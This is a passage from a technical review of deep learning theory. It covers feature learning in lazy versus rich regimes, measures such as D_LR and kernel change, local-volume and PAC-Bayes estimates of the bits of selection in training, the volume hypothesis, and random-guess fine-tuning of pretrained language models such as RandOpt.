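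A function-space distance measured only on the training examples would largely miss the second phase, because the outputs on those examples change mostly early, while the features are still close to their initial state.

### Whether lazy networks have changing features

The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* explains how a lazy network can change its output while its features stay fixed. The output is a sum over many units, so each unit needs to change only slightly. Since no unit's function changes noticeably in the limit of infinite width, the post argues that a unit could detect something like a car only if it already did so at initialization.

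Wentworth objected in the comments that a feature could be a combination of many units rather than a single one. The post's author agreed that some combinations change noticeably, but maintained that almost all do not.

The disagreement over whether features changed is partly about whether to measure single units, the whole layer, or the weighted sum that the next layer uses. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units with outputs of typical size 1, and each outgoing weight has a size of 0.01. If every unit changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the network's output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The layer's output vector has a length of about 100 and moves by a distance of 1, a relative change of 1%. It moves by the full 1 along the direction of the outgoing weights, but typically by only about 0.01 along a random direction.

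*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* argues for looking at the whole layer. In an experiment on text, it measured how far the last hidden layer had moved from its initial state:

| Width | Change in the whole layer | Largest change in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.096 |
| 30,000 | 10.6 | 0.138 |

The change in the whole layer is much larger than the change in any single unit, and it does not disappear at the greater width. But a wider layer's output vector is usually longer to begin with, and the table does not include relative changes. The largest single-unit change also grew with width, so the results at these two widths are not evidence that it vanishes. The paper also proves that the dot product between the layer's responses to two inputs changes during training, even in the limit of infinite width. The features therefore move together in some way, but the proof does not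 establish that the movement is large or useful.

In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) conclude that a network's predictions can look like those of a fixed-kernel method even though its features have adapted to the task. They analysed networks with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They averaged over all weight settings, weighting each by how well it fits the data and how likely it was beforehand, rather than following gradient descent. The average prediction had the same form as kernel regression with the initial kernel, apart from a rescaling. Yet the weights became correlated, and the distance between the two classes in the hidden layer changed in a way that depended on the labels.

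Corti and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of feature learning. Anyone who reports whether features changed needs to say which features they measured and how.

### Measures of feature learning

In *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure of feature learning that does not depend on the network's performance. They start from the observation that feature learning tends to leave a network with only as many features as it needs. A classifier with ten outputs, for example, needs about ten independent features in its last hidden layer.

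Their measure, D_LR, compares two kernels. The first is Σφₖ(x)φₖ(x′), where φₖ are the features that the last hidden layer computes. The second is the kernel that the layer would have if its features spanned only the network's output functions and a constant. D_LR is 1 minus the centered kernel alignment of the two, a similarity measure that resembles the cosine in kernel distance but subtracts averages first. It is 0 if the layer has no superfluous features and approaches 1 if most of them are superfluous. Calculating D_LR doesn't require the correct labels or the initial weights.

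Nam and colleagues compared D_LR with older measures on a four-layer digit classifier trained on 1,000 images. In one test, they used strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate, so the weights shrank almost to zero and accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. The similarity to the initial kernel fell from 1 to 0.20, which would suggest a lot of feature learning. D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating none.

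In a second test, they divided the targets by different numbers. Dividing by a larger number makes training lazier because the outputs don't have to move as far.

| Targets divided by | Test accuracy | D_LR | Similarity to initial kernel | Squared norm of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.7% | 0.049 | 0.068 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.11 | 0.041 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 88.3% | 0.56 | 0.052 | 3,200 |

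Only D_LR clearly separates the three networks. The similarity to the initial kernel is very low in all of them, and the weight norm hardly differs between them.

However, D_LR describes a network at only one moment. A pretrained network might have few superfluous features before fine-tuning starts, so a low value afterwards would not be evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. To measure change, researchers also need the value before training, but two networks with the same value can still have different features.

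### Feature learning without better generalization

Feature learning can also make a network worse. Nam and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images whose first ten pixels encoded the correct label, then tested them on images where those pixels encoded a random label. When they trained all the layers, the network learned to rely on the encoded labels and did poorly on the test. A network with only its last layer trained kept its initial features, used the whole image, and did better.

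Geiger and colleagues found that whether lazy training or feature learning works better depends on the architecture and the data. Fully connected networks often made fewer errors on images with lazy training. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did better on CIFAR-10 with feature learning. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard convolutional networks performed worse with lazy training, and concluded that it is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks.

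Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separate the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. They measure strength by how much the neural tangent kernel changes between the start and end of training. They measure quality by subtracting the trained network's test error from that of kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. On artificial "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the previous one, this gap became very large beyond about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel performed about equally well up to about 10,000 training examples.

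To test whether strength predicts quality, they also trained networks on shuffled labels, from which a network can't learn anything that helps on new data. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with the true ones. On the staircase functions, it changed more with the true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But this difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error stayed about the same.

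A large change in the kernel is therefore evidence that training left the linear regime, but it does not show whether the network found a pattern that holds beyond its training data. A network whose kernel changes little may still have found such a pattern, because its initial features may already suit the task.

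## Measuring search by probability and volume

Function-space distance and kernel change both compare a trained network with its own starting state. Another measure is how often random weights would produce a network like the trained one. If that almost never happens, training has found something rare, even if it moved the weights only slightly.

### Selection in bits

If a random draw from the initialization distribution hits a target with probability p, reaching the target amounts to log₂(1/p) bits of selection. In the two-weight model, one random draw in 69 gives an output within 0.1 of the target, so reaching that range amounts to 6.1 bits. One draw in 6,900 gives an output within 0.001, which amounts to 12.8 bits.

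The simplest way to hit a target is to draw whole networks at random until one succeeds, a method called Guess and Check. If each draw succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p guesses on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, relate this number to generalization. A procedure that tries about 1/p functions has in effect chosen from a list of that length. By a standard argument in learning theory, the number of training examples needed to trust such a choice grows with log(1/p), so a function needs fewer examples if random weights produce it often.

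The number of bits depends heavily on how narrowly we define the target. Any particular sequence of 100 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or 100 bits, even though nobody selected it. For a neural network, the target could be every network with a low loss, or only those that behave almost exactly like the trained one.

### Estimating local volume

Guessing cannot measure probabilities as small as those of real trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use geometry instead. Their target is a region around the trained weights. It contains every point that we can reach from those weights in a straight line without the KL divergence from the trained network exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that the initialization distribution gives to this region. To estimate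 it for a network with n weights, they:

1. pick a random direction u from the trained weights θ;
2. search along it for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cutoff;
3. add up the initialization density ρ along the way, as the integral of ρ(θ + tu) tⁿ⁻¹ from t = 0 to t = r;
4. repeat this for many directions, take the average, and multiply it by the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions.

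The integral includes the factor tⁿ⁻¹ because a narrow cone of directions widens with distance. In two dimensions with a density of 1, if a region extends 2 units in every direction, the integral along each direction is 2²/2 = 2. Multiplying by the circumference of the unit circle, 2π, gives 4π, the area of a circle of radius 2.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. Each factor of ten equals 3.32 bits, so this is about 1.2 billion bits, or roughly 39 per weight.

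### Why 1.2 billion bits is probably too many

The method tends to underestimate volume and therefore overestimate the number of bits. Volume depends on the nth power of distance, so a few very long directions can contribute almost all of it, and random sampling rarely finds them.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, so the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.4 units. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. For n weights, nearly every sample therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of about 7ⁿ, which adds 2.8 bits per weight to the estimate.

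Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find those directions from the averages of squared gradients that Adam stores. This gave larger volume estimates for Pythia, but they do not know how close the estimates are to the true volumes. Any large error is probably an underestimate, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ.

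The estimate also covers only the region around one network. Kishino and colleagues found that Pythia models with different random seeds typically differ by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, far more than a cutoff of 0.01 nats per token allows. An equally good model from another seed would therefore fall outside the cutoff. Part of the 1.2 billion bits describes which good model training happened to reach, and reaching any model of that quality would take fewer bits.

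Reordered copies of the same network also lie outside the region, but counting them would make little difference. ResNet50 has about 10^55,109 of them, which would change the measurement by only about 183,000 bits.

The choice of cutoff matters more. In the Pythia experiments, the volume shrank roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2. A cutoff ten times stricter would therefore add about 1.7 bits per weight, or 51 million bits in total.

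Comparisons between networks of the same design are easier to interpret than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with an extra loss term that rewarded bad answers on a separate "poison" set of images. Both fitted the training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, then fell below it at around step 30,000, when the loss on the poison set also diverged strongly from the loss on ordinary held-out images.

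### The best case for displacement

Under some assumptions, we can convert displacement into bits using PAC-Bayes bounds, which are theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds compare a prior, a distribution over weights that we fix before seeing the data, with a posterior that we choose afterwards.

Let the prior be a normal distribution centred on the initial weights w₀, with standard deviation σ for every weight. Let the posterior be the same distribution moved to the final weights w. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

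(‖x − w₀‖² − ‖x − w‖²)/(2σ²).

Averaged over the posterior, ‖x − w‖² is nσ² and ‖x − w₀‖² is nσ² + ‖w − w₀‖². The noise terms cancel, which leaves

KL(posterior‖prior) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) nats.

The information cost of training is thus the squared displacement divided by twice the squared noise tolerance. Here σ is how much random noise we can add to each weight before the training error rises noticeably. A common form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for m training examples:

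test error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)),

where both errors are averages over the noisy networks. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.05 and a displacement of 5, the cost is 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. The test error can then exceed the training error by at most 20 percentage points. Doubling the displacement raises the limit to 41 points.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019) presented evidence in *Generalization in Deep Networks: The Role of Distance from Initialization* that stochastic gradient descent implicitly limits how far a network's weights move from their initial values, and that this limit restricts the network's effective capacity. They left open why the distance stays limited and whether this is enough to explain generalization. Later that year, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, they reported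 that the distance grows with the number of training examples. As a result, some generalization bounds that depend on weight norms got worse with more data, although the networks' test error fell.

The conversion also requires the right tolerance for each direction. Suppose training moves a network by 0.05 in a direction that tolerates noise of 0.01, and drifts by 5 in another direction that tolerates noise of 10. With separate tolerances, the two movements contribute 12.5 and 0.125 nats, or about 18 bits in total. If we apply the stricter tolerance to both directions, the drift alone contributes 125,000 nats, and the total is about 180,000 bits.

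Hoy and colleagues' Countdown experiment shows how large this error can be. ES added noise of 0.0015 to each weight of its test copies. If we use that as the tolerance for every direction, GRPO's displacement of 1.00 comes to about 320,000 bits and ES's displacement of 87 comes to 2.4 billion, for the same gain in accuracy. Since ES would have drifted about as far with meaningless rewards, nearly all of its 2.4 billion bits come from movement that did not contribute to selection.

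Separate tolerances also remove the effect of rescaling a ReLU unit. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 multiplies both their movement and their tolerance by 10, so the penalty in the bound stays the same. But we must choose the tolerances without using the training data, or the bound must also account for that choice.

For small changes, this correction turns displacement into a function-space distance. Moving a length Δ along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix with eigenvalue λ changes the network's outputs by a KL divergence of about ½λΔ². If the tolerance σ is the distance at which this divergence reaches a cutoff ε, then σ² = 2ε/λ, and Δ²/(2σ²) is the divergence divided by 2ε.

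Scherlis and Belrose's description of a network also includes a squared distance, measured from zero, the centre of the initialization distribution, rather than from the run's own starting point. A weight that ends at five times its initial standard deviation adds about 18 bits through this term, so some of the 39 bits per weight for Pythia may reflect weights that grew large in training.

### Improbable results from few candidates

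A search can reach a very improbable result without trying many candidates. In the two-weight model, each step of gradient descent halves the error, so 12 steps bring the output within 0.001 of its target, while random guessing takes about 6,900 tries. Gradient descent gains about one bit per step here. Scoring N random candidates and keeping the best gains only about log₂ N bits, so each further bit doubles the number of candidates needed.

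Even if the true figure for the language model Pythia 31M were a thousandth of the estimate, random guessing would need about 2^1,200,000 tries, whereas Pythia's developers trained it for 143,000 steps. Gradient descent needs so few steps because each gradient gives the slope in all 31 million directions.

The reverse can also happen. ES with meaningless rewards would score thousands of models without selecting anything useful. Bits of selection describe the result of training, whether or not the process counts as selection in Demski's sense.

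### Whether gradient descent resembles random sampling

Many different networks fit the same training data. If random weights fit the data with probability P(fit), every successful method has to supply at least log₂(1/P(fit)) bits. Gradient descent supplies more if it tends to find networks that are rare even among those that fit. Researchers disagree about how strong this tendency is.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis. It holds that solutions that generalize well fill much more of weight space than solutions that generalize badly, so almost any method that fits the data will probably find a good one. Chiang and colleagues tested this by training networks with several methods that use no gradients, including Guess and Check. With very little training data, where such methods are practical, they reached test accuracy comparable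 to that of stochastic gradient descent.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had already compared the two distributions directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated this up to a million times from new random weights and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings counted as a different function. They then used a Gaussian process to estimate how often random weights that fit the training data would give each function. A Gaussian process describes random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide.

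The two distributions were very similar. A few tens of functions, out of about 10³⁰, made up 90% of the probability in both, and the two probabilities of a given function usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's design is the main reason for good generalization, although the choice of optimizer and its settings has smaller effects.

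Their comparison treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 images, so it gives little information about rarer differences. They also could not measure how often gradient descent finds functions with high error, because such functions never appeared in their samples.

In some models, gradient descent behaves differently from conditional sampling. In the two-weight model, it does not change the output on the input (4, −3), which starts anywhere from −7 to 7. Random weights that fit the training example give outputs between −3.67 and 3.63, so about 23% of gradient descent runs end at functions that conditional sampling cannot produce.

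In larger models, noise from random batches could in principle turn gradient descent into a sampler. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this would happen if the noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. Scherlis and Belrose point out that real noise is stronger in steeper directions, and consider exact sampling unlikely. They prefer a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which volume determines which low-loss region a run reaches but not where in that region it ends.

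Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disputed the volume hypothesis for small training sets. They compared random networks that fitted the data perfectly with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Making networks wider improved generalization, which they traced to the optimizer. Making them deeper hurt random and trained networks similarly, so they attributed that effect to the architecture. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein attribute Chiang and colleagues' earlier result to how those experiments initialized the networks and normalized the loss.

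*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) then found support for the hypothesis on larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, so they tested intermediate amounts with networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. In runs that sometimes took more than three weeks, their algorithm changed a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They could then estimate how many weight settings produce each combination from how strongly the algorithm had to steer away from it.

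The table gives test accuracy for the basic network. Its figure for the random solution is the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit every training example.

| Training images | Random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 digits | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 digits | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| 30 clothing | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
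| 300 clothing | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| 600 clothing | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap generally shrank with more data, though in a deeper network trained on digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Even with 600 images, gradient descent was 5 to 14 points better than a typical random solution, so it was still finding unusual networks. The close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found at 10,000 images fits the trend, but networks with only two possible values per weight may not behave like ordinary ones.

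Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, explain why more data could have this effect. A network trained on all 60,000 digit images also fits any 600 of them, and it generalizes far better than a network trained on only those 600. But training on the 600 images never produces it. Fan and colleagues measured how far each network's weights could move in random directions before the loss on the small set passed a threshold. The low-loss region around the better network was much smaller. Adding data shrinks both regions, but the worse network's region shrinks faster and eventually becomes the smaller of the two.

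On two other tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, training instead found networks with smaller regions than some of the alternatives. Fan and colleagues note that many small regions can together have more volume than a large one, so this result does not refute the volume hypothesis. For the same reason, the hypothesis is hard to test by measuring one region at a time.

### Random guesses around a pretrained model

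Guess and Check is hopeless for a randomly initialized language model but can work surprisingly well after pretraining. Gan and Isola added random noise to every weight of pretrained Qwen2.5 models and measured the solution density, the share of these guesses that improve a model's score by at least a given margin. Density rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 0% of 500 guesses around the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) did at least as well as the original, compared with 64% around the model with 32 billion weights. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Finding a guess that matches the large model on GSM8K therefore takes only about 0.6 bits of selection.

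They turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50, and lets them vote on every test answer. Each of the 50 is in the top 1%, which is worth about 6.6 bits. The table compares accuracy on Countdown after each method had used the same amount of training computation:

| Model | Original | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
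|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 64.8% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it uses 50 answers per question and the others use one. With voting, ES reached 61.9% on the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, slightly more than RandOpt. RandOpt also did worse than GRPO and ES at classifying chemical reactions with that model.

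These guesses are far from the pretrained weights. Adding noise of scale σ to d weights moves a model by about σ√d. RandOpt used scales of 0.001 to 0.003, so its guesses around a model with 3 billion weights typically lie 55 to 164 away. In Hoy and colleagues' Countdown experiment, GRPO moved a slightly larger model by only 1.00. A change worth 6.6 bits can therefore move the weights many times farther than an entire reinforcement learning run.

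The number of bits is small only because the guesses start from a pretrained model, and most of the selection happened during pretraining. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models that had not been pretrained, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size.

Some of the improvement is also superficial, because a strict checker marks a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format. Gan and Isola found that when RandOpt was applied to the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, it fixed only the format of the answer on 19.0% of the GSM8K test problems and corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3%. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

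Gröger, Wen and Brbić later repeated the search on a smaller scale in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026). They made 300 guesses for each of 18 models, kept the best 20, and tested these on new problems. On GSM8K, some of the selected guesses still improved the model for 12 of the 18 models. On average, only 20% of the selected guesses held up, so many had probably scored well by luck on the problems used to choose them.

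Gröger and colleagues explain the successes by volume. They found that adding one fixed vector per layer to a model's internal activations, the same for every input, worked about as well as a standard fine-tuning method. They infer that the model already has the skill and only needs to be moved into the region where the skill is used. To measure the size of that region for each of nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a letter cipher, they scaled and rotated the trained vectors and checked how much of the improvement remained. Random search found a lasting improvement in 17% of cases for the widest quarter of regions and in none for the narrowest quarter.
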